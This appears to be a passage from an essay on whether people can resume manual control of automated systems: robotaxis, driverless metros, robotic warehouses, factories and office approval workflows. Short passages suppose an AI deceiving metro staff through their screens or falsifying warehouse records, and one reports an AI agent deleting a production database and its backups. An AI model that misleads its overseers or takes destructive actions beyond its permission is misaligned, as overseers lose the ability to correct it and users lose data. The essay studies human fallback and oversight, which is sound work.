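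NHTSA also wants to know whether Tesla certified the Cybercab with temporary controls. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) points out that if Tesla fitted a pedal for the certification and then removed it, the company may have broken the rule against disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", which leaves open the possibility that it had temporary ones.

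Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. The public version of its answer is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA had apparently not announced a decision by early November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla counts the joystick as a brake control or has some other argument.

The joystick could also cause trouble under the proposed rules. They are meant to remove unnecessary equipment, but the relief applies only to vehicles without manually operated driving controls. If NHTSA decided that an on-screen joystick was such a control, the Cybercab would have to meet all the existing requirements, including the one for a foot brake. Tesla could avoid this by deleting the joystick, but responders would then lose the only control they can use to drive the car out of the way.

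### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, many driverless cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at once during a power cut in San Francisco. The cars had ordinary steering wheels and pedals. They could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but often sent remote staff a request for confirmation first, and the requests piled up faster than the staff could answer them. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, and one ambulance was stuck for 40 minutes. Accounts differ on whether a figure of about 1,500 refers to stalled cars or to stalls. It almost certainly refers to stalls, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area at the time, and one car can stall several times.

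The steering wheels made the cars simple to move once someone permitted to drive them had arrived, but they did not prevent the blockages. If the 63 cars had been Cybercabs, Tesla's staff would first have tried to move them remotely. Where that failed, a responder could have asked for the joystick, but the request would have gone to a support centre that was probably as overloaded as Waymo's. The remaining cars would have needed tow trucks.

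Stalled cars could take much longer to clear if they have no steering wheels. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to reach a stalled car and drive it to the kerb, and an hour for a tow crew to reach it, load it with all four wheels off the ground and unload it elsewhere. Ten people could then clear 63 cars with steering wheels in 2 hours and 20 minutes, while ten tow crews would need 7 hours to clear 63 cars without them. The city would also have to find ten suitable tow trucks during a blackout and get them through the same traffic. A loaded truck without a cab, like the one Einride runs for Lidl in Germany, would be even harder to move because it would need a heavy recovery vehicle.

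Delays like these are dangerous, but they last only hours. The blackout is evidence that cars without controls are harder to clear off the road. It does not show that a city could not go back to human drivers, since San Francisco still had its ordinary taxis, buses and private cars that evening.

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code deals with overriding driverless cars, but the duty to provide for an override covers vehicles "equipped with an override system". Read literally, this means a company takes on a legal duty by fitting an override and avoids it by leaving the override out. The proposed federal brake rule has the same flaw, because a driverless car that keeps its pedals has to meet every requirement written for human drivers, and one without them is excused. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring a result, for example that two people without special equipment can move any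 stalled car to the kerb within ten minutes. Manufacturers could then choose between a steering wheel, a joystick that needs no approval, and a mechanical release that lets the car roll.

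## Driverless metro lines and the manual controls they keep

Driverless metros are much older than driverless cars. The first fully automated line opened in 1981, and at the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had at least one, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association for public transport. These made up 14 percent of the world's 831 metro lines, or about 116. Riyadh has since opened six more, and the number in China is rising rapidly, according to Bačić's *China*.

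Many driverless metro trains still have a driving desk. It is a residual control, meaning a manual control that the operator keeps but never uses in normal passenger service. Unlike the Cybercab's joystick, the desk was part of the operating plan from the start, and operators have decades of experience with it.

### The grades of automation

The international standard IEC 62267 sorts metros by how much of the work the system does. The table summarises the version in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. Each grade of automation (GoA) adds to the one above it in the table.

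| Grade | What the system does | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Sets a safe route, keeps trains apart and partly supervises their speed | Drive, watch the track, work the doors |
| GoA2 | Accelerates and brakes | Watch the track, work the doors, handle emergencies |
| GoA3 | Watches for people and obstacles on the track | Handle emergencies on board and sometimes work the doors |
| GoA4 | Works the doors and puts trains into service | Help with emergencies from the control room |

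At Grade of Automation 0 (GoA0), staff are responsible for everything, including the distance to the train in front. London's Docklands Light Railway is roughly a GoA3 line, with no driver but an employee on every train. A GoA4 train can run with no staff on board.

A GoA4 line therefore needs neither drivers nor cabs, and passengers can sit at the front window. Often it also lacks lineside signals, because the control system sends each train its permission to move as data. Staff can still drive a train by hand from the desk, typically a small panel under a locked cover at the front, but on such lines they have no signals to read. Vancouver's transport authority, TransLink, is adding signs along the track for manual driving as part of its station upgrades, according to its *Building Capacity for the Future*.

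### Rescuing one train

On Sydney's driverless metro, the people who drive in an emergency have another job the rest of the time. They walk through the trains helping passengers, and their training includes driving a train to the nearest safe location, according to Sydney Metro's *Meet our Customer Journey Coordinators*. If a train stops and nobody knows why, Metro Trains Sydney's *Protecting rail traffic* (2025) prescribes these steps:

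1. The employee on the train asks the traffic controller for permission to drive it five metres forward.
2. The employee turns a switch to a restricted manual mode. If the train still doesn't move, a second switch bypasses the automatic train control.
3. If either attempt works, the employee tells the controller and asks for authority to continue to the nearest station.
4. If both fail, the employee reports this and prepares to help as instructed.

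The train then runs slowly. The British guidance calls for a speed cap on trains driven from such a desk but lets the operator set the limit. The driver may also have less protection than usual. In Sydney, temporary speed limits apply automatically to trains in unattended mode and in a "protected" manual mode, but controllers have to warn the drivers of other manually operated trains about the limits, according to Metro Trains Sydney's *Communications Based Train Control (CBTC) systems* (2025).

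Soon after the line opened in 2019, a train lost contact with the control system between two stations. A coordinator drove it to the next station, Cherrybrook, and the passengers then continued on the same train, as SBS's *Driverless train moved by 'coordinator'* reported. The problem was over within 25 minutes, according to Macleay Argus' *Driverless train moved by coordinator*.

For a single train, the desk meets the five conditions of operability quite well. Permission comes from a controller who works for the operator, and it seems to depend on rules rather than an electronic lock. This helps if the software is at fault, but it also lets people make mistakes. In Toronto in 2020, a train in manual mode left a storage track without clear authorization and nearly got in the way of a passenger train under automatic control. TSE (2021), a team of train-control specialists, investigated the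 incident for the city's transit operator. The line was not driverless, but a driverless line has the same problem whenever a hand-driven train shares the track with automatic ones.

Copenhagen also has roving stewards who can drive the trains, according to its operator, Metro Service. METRO Magazine reported that staff can also control trains manually from the control centre. Neither method helps if the train can't move. The day after the metro opened in October 2002, a train broke down in a tunnel and technicians could not find the fault. After 20 minutes, nearly 300 passengers had to walk to the nearest station, according to The Baltic Times' *Day-old Danish metro system grinds to a halt* (2002).

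### The SkyTrain shutdowns of July 2014

Vancouver's SkyTrain had two large failures within a week, which McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014) reconstructed almost minute by minute. At 4:38 pm on 17 July, one of the four computers that controlled the trains failed, and every train in its zone stopped. The more than 40 attendants and supervisors on duty across the network took 24 minutes to reach the first train.

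The attendants could drive the trains, but a safety rule allowed only one train to move by hand at a time, so an attendant who had reached a train might have to wait there with the passengers. It was hot, and after about half an hour some passengers opened the doors and walked off along the track. The control centre then had to cut the power for their safety, so nobody could drive any train on that section. It took two hours to get everyone off.

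Meanwhile, technicians had traced the failure to a circuit board more than 20 years old. The spares had different connectors, so the technicians took a board from a training simulator, and the computer was working again at 7:50 pm. But it no longer had the trains' locations, so staff had to drive each train to a place on the track where the computer could recognise it. Service was back to normal at 10:33 pm, almost six hours after the failure.

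On SkyTrain, restarting the automation required manual driving. SkyTrain could have avoided this by including an available module for restarting trains automatically when it upgraded its control software in 1994. Vancouver's Canada Line, which opened in 2009, has one. For an ordinary breakdown, a module like this is probably more useful than a better driving desk, but it doesn't help people who want to stop using the automation.

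The second shutdown began on 21 July, when an electrician with an uninsulated screwdriver caused a short circuit that blacked out the control room. The trains were still running normally, but the staff could not see this and assumed the trains had stopped. They reset the main power switch, which briefly cut off the control computers and stopped nearly 60 trains wherever they were. If the staff had known the trains were running, they could have brought them all into stations before the reset. The computers were working again within an hour, but getting the trains back into service took another four hours.

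The power cut accidentally misled staff about what was happening on the line, and this part of the incident matters most for AI. Staff who suspected the AI running a metro would have to decide which trains to stop and which to move, and if the AI also controlled their screens, it could mislead them deliberately. A driver at the front window can see the next few hundred metres of track, but only the control room has a picture of the whole line.

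McNeil Management Services recommended letting staff drive several trains by hand at once and having enough staff to reach any stopped train in about 20 minutes. A year later, a motor failure left 19 trains stuck. About 100 staff reached 15 of them within that time, according to Surrey Now-Leader's *Shutdown response gets 'C' from SkyTrain troubleshooter*. The disruption lasted two and a half hours. The extra staff presumably helped, but the control computers had not failed this time, so comparing it with the earlier six-hour disruption is not quite fair.

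### Forty trains and six drivers

The number of qualified staff limits how many trains can be driven by hand at once, even if every train has a driving desk. Suppose a line has 40 trains and six qualified staff, and a control system failure stops every train. On a busy line, about half the trains would be at platforms, as McNeil Management Services estimated for SkyTrain, and their passengers could get out. The other 20 would be between stations, and the staff could drive only six of them at a time.

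If an employee needs 20 minutes to reach a train and 10 more to get permission and drive it to a platform, six employees can rescue six trains in the first half hour and all 20 in two hours. If only one train may move at a time, as in Vancouver in 2014, the last passengers get out after 3 hours and 40 minutes. Both times are optimistic, because another stopped train will often be at the next platform, and someone has to move it first.

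Passengers lose patience after about 30 minutes, when 14 of the 20 trains are still waiting. If people on one of them force the doors and the control room cuts the power, the rescue stops on that whole section. The number of trains rescued in the first half hour therefore matters more than the average speed of the rescue, and it depends on how many qualified people are already on or near the trains.

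Running a service is harder still. Six drivers can operate six of the 40 trains, or 15 percent of the fleet, and at half the usual speed they would provide 7.5 percent of normal service. To keep all 40 trains moving for 20 hours a day, the operator would need more than 130 drivers every day, each driving for six hours. Even then it could not keep to the timetable, because SkyTrain ran a train every 108 seconds in 2014, and people driving by sight at low speed cannot safely follow each other that closely.

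Using the desk is therefore too slow. The desk would work much better on a line with an employee on every train, because all 40 trains would have someone who could drive from the first minute.

Even 7.5 percent of a metro could carry many people. A SkyTrain train holds up to 500 people, about as many as ten buses, so six trains could carry as many people at once as 60 buses. Vancouver's main bus company had only about 20 spare buses in the rush hour. If drivers are scarce, each can carry more people by driving a metro train than a bus, provided that the power is on. The trains would also have to avoid junctions if staff can't set the points without the control system. Six drivers might only be able to run a shuttle on one straight stretch of track, but that could be well worth having. An operator would need to plan and practise this limited service in advance.

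The hurdle may be as much legal as practical. Safeworking is the set of arrangements that keep trains safely apart. Metro Trains Sydney's *Suspending the system of Safeworking* (2025) allows only the chief executive or the general manager for operations to authorise suspending such a system, and only if the existing special procedures would not let trains run. This limit is sensible, and it leaves the decision to two people rather than to a supplier or the automation.

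### Why operators keep the desk

Metro trains can't overtake, so a broken one blocks every train behind it. That gives operators a strong reason of their own to keep a means of moving it. The owner of a stalled robotaxi has less reason, since most of the people stuck behind it are not its customers. Metro operators also use manual driving to bring trains back from special maintenance, and Sydney's coordinators helped test new trains before they entered service.

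There are reasons to drop the desk too. It takes up space at the front of the train, passengers may tamper with it, and staff who rarely drive need regular practice. The British guidance doesn't require one. Under it, operators should have a plan for a failed train, which must either let the train "limp home" or make it safe for staff to approach. Once the passengers are off, staff may recover the train by driving it from an onboard console, driving it remotely, or sending a recovery train.

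Remote driving, a recovery train and a driving desk on every train may be equally good for one broken train, but not when a whole line fails. Remote driving needs a data link, and lost communication stopped the trains in both Sydney and Vancouver. A recovery train would have to push or tow the first stalled train before it could reach the next. Only a desk on every train lets staff start moving trains in several places at once. An operator could still follow the guidance and leave the desks out, because the guidance deals with getting people and trains to safety and does not require anyone to be able to run the service by hand.

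Staff are the main expense in keeping manual operation possible. McNeil Management Services estimated that putting staff on every SkyTrain train could cost almost 20 million Canadian dollars a year, nearly a fifth of the operating budget. A 1993 review had already recommended on-board attendants who could drive during outages, according to The Georgia Straight's *SkyTrain shutdown review from 20 years ago ignored, expert says*. SkyTrain kept the control desks but did not add the attendants, and an operator that considers only ordinary breakdowns may well find this the best value.

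If an AI ran such a line and the operator lost trust in it, staff could cut the power and clear the trains by hand, as long as the bypass switch takes the AI out of the path between the desk and the motors. The city would then have to rely mostly on buses until the operator had installed another control system or trained enough drivers. Going back to drivers would be slow, would mean fewer trains, and might require new signals. But the trains would already have manual controls, unlike a fleet of Cybercabs.

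## Warehouses and factories built for machines only

Some warehouses and factories are built around machines, so there is nowhere to send a person if the control system fails. A metro operator, by comparison, can still send someone to the front of a train. People may not fit into the space, manage the loads or keep up with the speed, or they may contaminate the product. This goes further than leaving out a steering wheel, because adding a control panel would not let anyone in. Dense storage grids are built this way, but many factories reputed to run without people are not.

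### How a storage grid works

AutoStore, a Norwegian maker of storage systems, grew out of an electronics distributor whose new warehouse filled up within months. The distributor did not want to pay for another building, so it looked for a way to get rid of the areas "only filled with air" (Haraldseid, 2024, *Fire Protection, research and testing*), much of which was aisle space.

In an AutoStore grid, plastic bins stand directly on top of one another in columns, and an aluminium frame holds the columns side by side with no room to walk between them. Robots drive on tracks along the top. To fetch a product, a robot lifts bins off a column until it reaches the right one, then carries that bin to a port, a workstation where a person takes out the goods. AutoStore (2024) put its fleet at about 70,000 robots.

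The robots put each bin back on top after use, so popular goods stay near the surface and slow sellers sink. Typically 80 percent of order lines come from 20 percent of the products, according to Haraldseid, and the robots rarely need to dig to the bottom.

As a result, the layout also changes all day. To find a jar of olives, a person needs two software records, one showing which bin holds the olives and one showing where that bin is now. Element Logic, which installs AutoStore systems, tells customers to keep the record of bin contents up to date and to back up all critical data.

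### Fetching a bin by hand

Pio sells a version of this system that uses AutoStore's robots. It publishes instructions for clearing faults on the grid, which give a good idea of how a person could retrieve a bin while the system is stopped:

1. The employee looks up the bin's position in the software and stops the system, as in Pio's *Robots could not get bin in cell*.
2. The employee goes out onto the grid on a service vehicle. Only people who have completed Pio's course may do this.
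3. The employee moves a robot over the column and uses it to take off the bins above the right one. Pio's *Inside the grid* warns, "Do not move bins manually!"
4. For each bin, the employee presses buttons on the robot to lower the lift, grip the bin and raise it. According to Pio's *How to use robot's manual bin lift*, the robot can release a bin only on top of another bin, at the bottom of the grid or in a port, so the employee has to set it down on a neighbouring column.
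5. The employee lifts the right bin and takes out the goods.

Even this "manual" method needs a working robot with a charged battery. The employee takes over from the planning software, not from the machine.

Suppose a person takes 2 minutes to move one bin out of the way and 10 minutes to reach the column and empty the right bin. The table compares these guesses with the digging times Haraldseid gives for the robots.

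| Position of the bin | Robot digging under software control | Person working a robot by its buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the column | 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Eighth from the top | 1 minute 17 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Sixteenth from the top | 3 minutes 36 seconds | 40 minutes |

An employee would therefore retrieve between one and a half and six bins an hour. An order for 40 different groceries, with 32 of the bins on top and 8 in eighth position, would take about eight and a half hours. At that rate, a warehouse with 30,000 orders a week would need about 6,400 people working 40 hours each. Filling many orders from each opened bin might cut the number to a tenth, but even that would be far too many people to work on top of a grid.

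All of this assumes that the employee knows where the bins are. Bins stay in place once the robots stop, so a list printed at that moment remains correct except for bins that people move. Without a list, someone would have to search, and going through 20,000 bins at 2 minutes each would take 28 days of work around the clock. The records can also be wrong in ordinary use. Kardex's *Robot attempts and fails to pick up a bin* covers the case of a bin that is in a stack but missing from the software's record of that stack. An AI that controlled the records could falsify them, so the owner would need a recent copy that the AI cannot change.

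If the robots have stopped working too, people can take the grid apart. *Top–Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* (2024), a guide for fire departments, includes a sample plan for an auto-parts warehouse with a grid 20 feet high. Crews remove the plastic side panels, pull out the metal columns without special tools, and tunnel inwards, propping up the structure where necessary. They first have to check that no robot is overhead, since each weighs about 300 pounds. This wrecks the storage system, so it might be worth doing to rescue a stock of insulin, but not to fill orders.

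Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce (2025) consulted more than 40 specialists for *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* and concluded that dense robotic systems are often difficult or impossible to operate by hand during outages. One retail executive told them that when something fails in one of these systems, "you have to stop completely and cannot operate."

Owners have reason to accept this, since AutoStore advertises 99.8 percent uptime, or about 17 and a half hours of downtime a year, and few firms would give up floor space for aisles to cover that. They restart the system or, if they can't wait, duplicate it. Rodríguez García and colleagues found that some pharmaceutical companies keep three copies of their warehouse systems, along with two grid connections, diesel generators and two telecom providers. Like the X-29's analog computers, these backups are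 also machines, and having three copies of a program doesn't help if nobody trusts it.

### The fires at Andover and Erith

Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its warehouse technology, has built storage grids of its own design. Serious fires in two of them have shown how hard it can be to reach the inside of a grid, even for professional crews with heavy equipment.

The warehouse at Andover in southern England had two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019). Neither was designed for human access. At 1:41 am on 5 February 2019, an electrical fault set fire to a robot while it was charging. The detection system did not detect the fire, and an engineer noticed it only at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out and switched the sprinklers off for five minutes. They called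 the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

By then the fire was deep among densely packed goods and, in the authority's words, "impossible to access". Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the building had no openings high up and that firefighters had to cut holes in the roof. They tried hoses, foam and an ultra-high-pressure lance without success. The fire lasted four days and destroyed the warehouse.

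The late call and the interrupted sprinklers make it hard to tell how much of the loss was due to the lack of aisles. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) concluded that, given those early mistakes, nothing the fire service did could have saved the building. According to IFSEC Global, an unnamed firefighter told The Times that robots were still moving across the grid when crews went in, but Ocado maintained that a safety system had stopped them as soon as the alarm went off.

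The fire at Erith, in south-east London, did much less damage than the one at Andover. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided and caught fire. The sprinklers worked, about 800 staff left the building, and around 100 firefighters had the fire under control in 13 and a half hours, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade also called this fire "deep seated", but it damaged less than 1 percent of the grid. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) credits this to protective measures, many of them added after the Andover fire.

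More than 99 percent of the grid was undamaged. Even so, Ocado had to shut the automation down for several days and cancelled about 300,000 orders, losing an estimated £35 million in sales, according to Rodríguez García and colleagues. People could not simply walk in and collect the food, so Ocado relied on its other warehouses, a reserve that a company with a single grid would not have had.

Manufacturers are trying to make it unnecessary for people to have access during a fire. Haraldseid describes four tests in which engineers set fire to a grid of 860 bins. In the first, people had to finish putting the fire out. After the engineers raised the water pressure, the sprinklers put out the fires in the other three without help, but the grid was only about 4 metres square. The Nordic insurer If warns in *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* that sprinklers alone will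 most likely not fully extinguish a fire, and advises owners to keep dismantling tools on site.

After a fire destroyed its Andover warehouse, Ocado rebuilt it as a robot grid. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire* reports that the new building can handle up to 59,000 deliveries a week, while the old one processed 30,000 orders. Ocado could have built a warehouse with aisles instead, since the original investment was already lost, but it evidently still thought a grid was better for business. It also sells the technology to other grocers, and a warehouse with aisles would have been poor advertising. Still, the case suggests that owners may stay with machine-only sites even when going back would not mean scrapping anything.

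### Factories that are said to run in the dark

A lights-out factory supposedly needs so few people that its owner can switch off the lights. The usual example is Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer of robots and machine-tool controls. Its robots have reportedly built other robots since 2001, running unattended for up to 30 days at a time. Even if this is true, people still come back every month to bring materials, replace worn tools and repair whatever has broken. The claim is also about particular production runs, and Fanuc as a whole employs thousands of people.

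The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi makes similar claims for its smartphone plant in Beijing's Changping district, which it says runs around the clock with its key processes fully automated. A published figure for the plant's automation is 81 percent. Both can be true if the remaining 19 percent falls outside the key processes, but the plant would then still need people.

The number of workers needed depends on what the percentage measures, which could be steps, machines or hours of labour. Xiaomi gives the plant's capacity as 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. If each phone needed two minutes of work by hand, about 40 people would have to be working at any moment. With shifts and days off, that means a staff of roughly 170, not counting any technicians.

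The reported number of remaining staff tends to shrink as a story about an automated factory spreads. A Philips shaver plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, is often listed as a lights-out factory with 128 robots and only nine people, but John Markoff reported several dozen workers per shift in the New York Times in 2012.

People can often still work in a dark factory if they turn the lights on. Machine tools have doors and control panels so that people can set them up, and a person can often load a part that a robot normally loads. Fences keep people away from fast robot arms only while the arms are moving. In a storage grid, by contrast, the stock itself blocks people, even after every robot has stopped.

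People can't do some steps in phone manufacturing by hand, however the factory is designed. A placement machine can put tens of thousands of components an hour on circuit boards, and the smallest are less than half a millimetre long. But such machines have run on conventional programs for decades, so a manufacturer that removed an AI from the plant's scheduling could keep using them.

### Wafer carriers in chip plants

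Modern chip plants exclude people in several ways. They make chips on 300-millimetre silicon discs called wafers, which travel in sealed plastic carriers that hold up to 25. A full carrier weighs roughly 8 or 9 kilograms. Vehicles on ceiling rails lower it to one machine after another, for hundreds of steps over two or three months.

People can carry these wafer boxes by hand. The boxes can have handles, and the platforms where the machines receive them are at about waist height. The sealed box protects the wafers from the skin flakes and fibres that people shed, so cleanliness is less of an obstacle to carrying them by hand.

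Moving wafers by hand would take too many trips. If a plant makes 2,000 carrier moves an hour and each takes a person 5 minutes, it would need about 170 people carrying at all times, each lifting around 100 kilograms an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour shift. Many carriers would also be out of reach on storage shelves under the ceiling, and a stumble could ruin a load of wafers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Staff can keep a few important machines supplied by hand during a fault, but only as a temporary measure.

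The move to overhead transport took away people's ability to keep the whole chip plant supplied by hand, which was easier with the smaller, lighter wafers of older plants. People could never make the chips themselves by hand, since the machines draw patterns measured in nanometres and there has never been a manual way to do that.

### Two redesigns that left room for people

Tesla tried to automate the final assembly of its Model 3 far more than other carmakers did. In this stage, a factory fits seats, wiring, trim and other parts to a painted body. The robots did some of the work poorly. One kept failing to pick up the fibreglass mats it was supposed to lay on battery packs, and Tesla eventually found that the car did not need the mats. The company also tore out a complicated network of conveyors for delivering parts. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation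 at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans are "underrated."

That June, Tesla built an extra assembly line in a large tent beside its factory in Fremont, California. The work took about three weeks and used spare equipment. In the last week of the month, Tesla made just over 5,000 Model 3s, about a fifth of them in the tent.

Tesla's tent line shows that a manufacturer can bring back manual work in weeks, at least for part of the process. Workers on the line assembled parts they could lift and see, using methods that other car factories had used for decades. The line still depended on robots, because the welded and painted bodies came from Tesla's automated shops. Tesla also had a strong commercial reason to change, since the robots were delaying production. An owner whose automation works well but seems untrustworthy would lose output by switching to manual work.

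IBM designed the Proprinter, a printer launched in 1985, for assembly by robots at a plant in Charlotte, North Carolina. Because the robots of the time were clumsy, the engineers cut the number of parts and made them snap together without screws. By the figures usually quoted, it had about 65 percent fewer parts than the Epson printer IBM had sold before, and a person could assemble it by hand in about 3 minutes instead of half an hour.

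The Proprinter is a counterexample to premise 3 of the ratchet argument, even if the premise covers only redesign meant to do without operators. IBM redesigned the printer for robots to assemble, but the changes made assembly by hand about ten times faster.

### Which features decide the outcome

The layout of a site is a better guide to whether people could take over from the machines than the number of robots or the percentage of automation. The Proprinter's engineers simplified the product, which usually helps whoever assembles it, whether person or machine. The designers of storage grids filled in the space around the product, which helps only machines that can work without that space.

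The most useful test is whether a person can reach and handle the items once every machine has stopped. People can do this on Tesla's assembly line and at most machine tools, but not in a storage grid. Where they can, the next test is how much slower they are than the machines. A site running at a tenth of the machines' speed could still supply a hospital or a few customers, but at a hundredth it is practically closed. Information matters as much as space, because wide aisles are of little use if nobody knows what is on the shelves.

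AutoStore has been developing its system for more than 20 years, so a grocer that stopped trusting the AI managing its grid could probably go back to a simpler program if the robots accepted that program's commands and the bin records were accurate.

In case that fails, owners can keep some of their stock outside the grid. In the auto-parts warehouse in the fire departments' sample plan, ordinary racks for large items take up 40,000 square feet, about a quarter of the storage floor, and the grid takes up the other 115,000. The plan also lists six propane forklifts and maintenance staff certified to drive them, so people could keep shipping items from the racks while the grid is stopped. A grocer or a medical supplier could use such racks for the few products that customers can't do without.

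## Removing human approval steps from workflows

An office process may have checkpoints where it pauses for a person's decision, and these can be removed just as aisles or a steering wheel can. When a company removes a checkpoint, the process usually gets faster the same day.

When a bank requires a loan officer to sign off on each loan, no money goes out until the officer decides. The officer sees the application and its supporting documents, and can refuse the loan. If the loan goes bad, a named person has to explain why the bank made it.

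A human approval step can provide a pause before a decision takes effect, a view of the case, and the power to refuse. A process can lose some of these and keep the others. A loan officer who gets only a credit score and a button still provides a pause but can't examine the case. An officer whose manager complains about every refusal has little real power to refuse. An appeal procedure lets someone review the case and overturn the decision, but usually only after the decision has taken effect.

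### Straight-through processing

Banks and insurers use the term straight-through processing for transactions that run from start to finish without anyone handling them. When a customer enters a payment, software checks the account details, the balance and the sanctions lists, then sends the money. In 2016 the American insurer Lemonade paid a claim for a stolen coat in three seconds. Few customers would want to go back to having clerks retype payment orders, which was slow and led to mistakes.

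Most of these systems send cases that fail a rule to a queue, where staff decide them one by one. The firm therefore still has a screen for viewing a case, a way to refuse it and some employees who know how to judge it. But these employees see only the cases that the rules pick out.

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 shows how much depends on those rules. Thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders in the central bank's name, worth $951 million. Five, worth $101 million, went through. The Fed held the other 30 for review, reportedly because the address of a bank in Manila contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of a shipping company under sanctions. One of the five payments, for $20 million, came back after a bank along the way noticed that the thieves had misspelt "foundation". Checkpoints saved most of the money, but the orders reached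 them partly by luck.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. Software compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people reported to the benefits agency. If the figures didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

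Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and received benefits, with no other income, for the other half. Averaged over the year, their wages come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have been earning while they reported no income. An officer with the payslips would have seen at once that there was no debt.

Before the scheme, officers investigated about 20,000 such cases a year and could ask employers for records. After the government removed the officers from the process, it was soon starting about 20,000 cases a week. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of this.

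In 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that removing the human element at the start was a key factor in the harm. It also found that the scheme's income averaging was unlawful. An officer under orders to average incomes would have produced the same false debts more slowly. The unlawful debts continued even after later versions of the scheme brought staff back into parts of the process. Human approval would have protected people only if officers had been free to reject the method.

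Appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings in those cases but continued to use averaging in others.

Legal rights to human review mostly work like appeals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. It allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then generally ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by having a clerk confirm the score. Britain relaxed its version in 2025 but kept the right to ask for a human. These rights keep some reviewers employed, but only enough to handle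 the cases of people who complain.

### Coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could also turn off all the prompts.

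In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often users let an AI agent run with full automatic approval. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

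Experienced users had apparently switched from approving the agent's actions to watching it work. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but the agent now keeps going unless they interrupt it, whereas before it waited for their approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

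In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier, which is a separate automated check, allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. When Anthropic first released the mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might still allow some risky actions. But a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with approval prompts off, and for those users the classifier would add a check.

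### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Developers also have a later checkpoint, when a finished change is submitted as a "pull request" and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this checkpoint at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

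He and colleagues studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after, then subtract the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use did not change. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. It is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start and how much to use it. The researchers cautiously estimate a gain of about 1.5 times.

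Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People commented on more pull requests in total, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that nobody had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. To comment on 39 percent again, staff would have to write nearly twice as many reviews as they do now.

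The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that this measure doesn't capture outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. It also wouldn't capture a harmful change that nobody had noticed. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests and reviewed most of them, so an error caused by a flaw common to both tools could get through without a person seeing it.

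### Were the checkpoints rubber stamps?

A company loses little by removing an approval step if people approved everything anyway. This sometimes happened even when a great deal of money was at stake. In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank payment meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. All three believed that the on-screen settings would keep the loan principal inside the bank. Citibank instead sent the lenders nearly $900 million of its own money, and it took two years in court to establish its right to the part they had kept.

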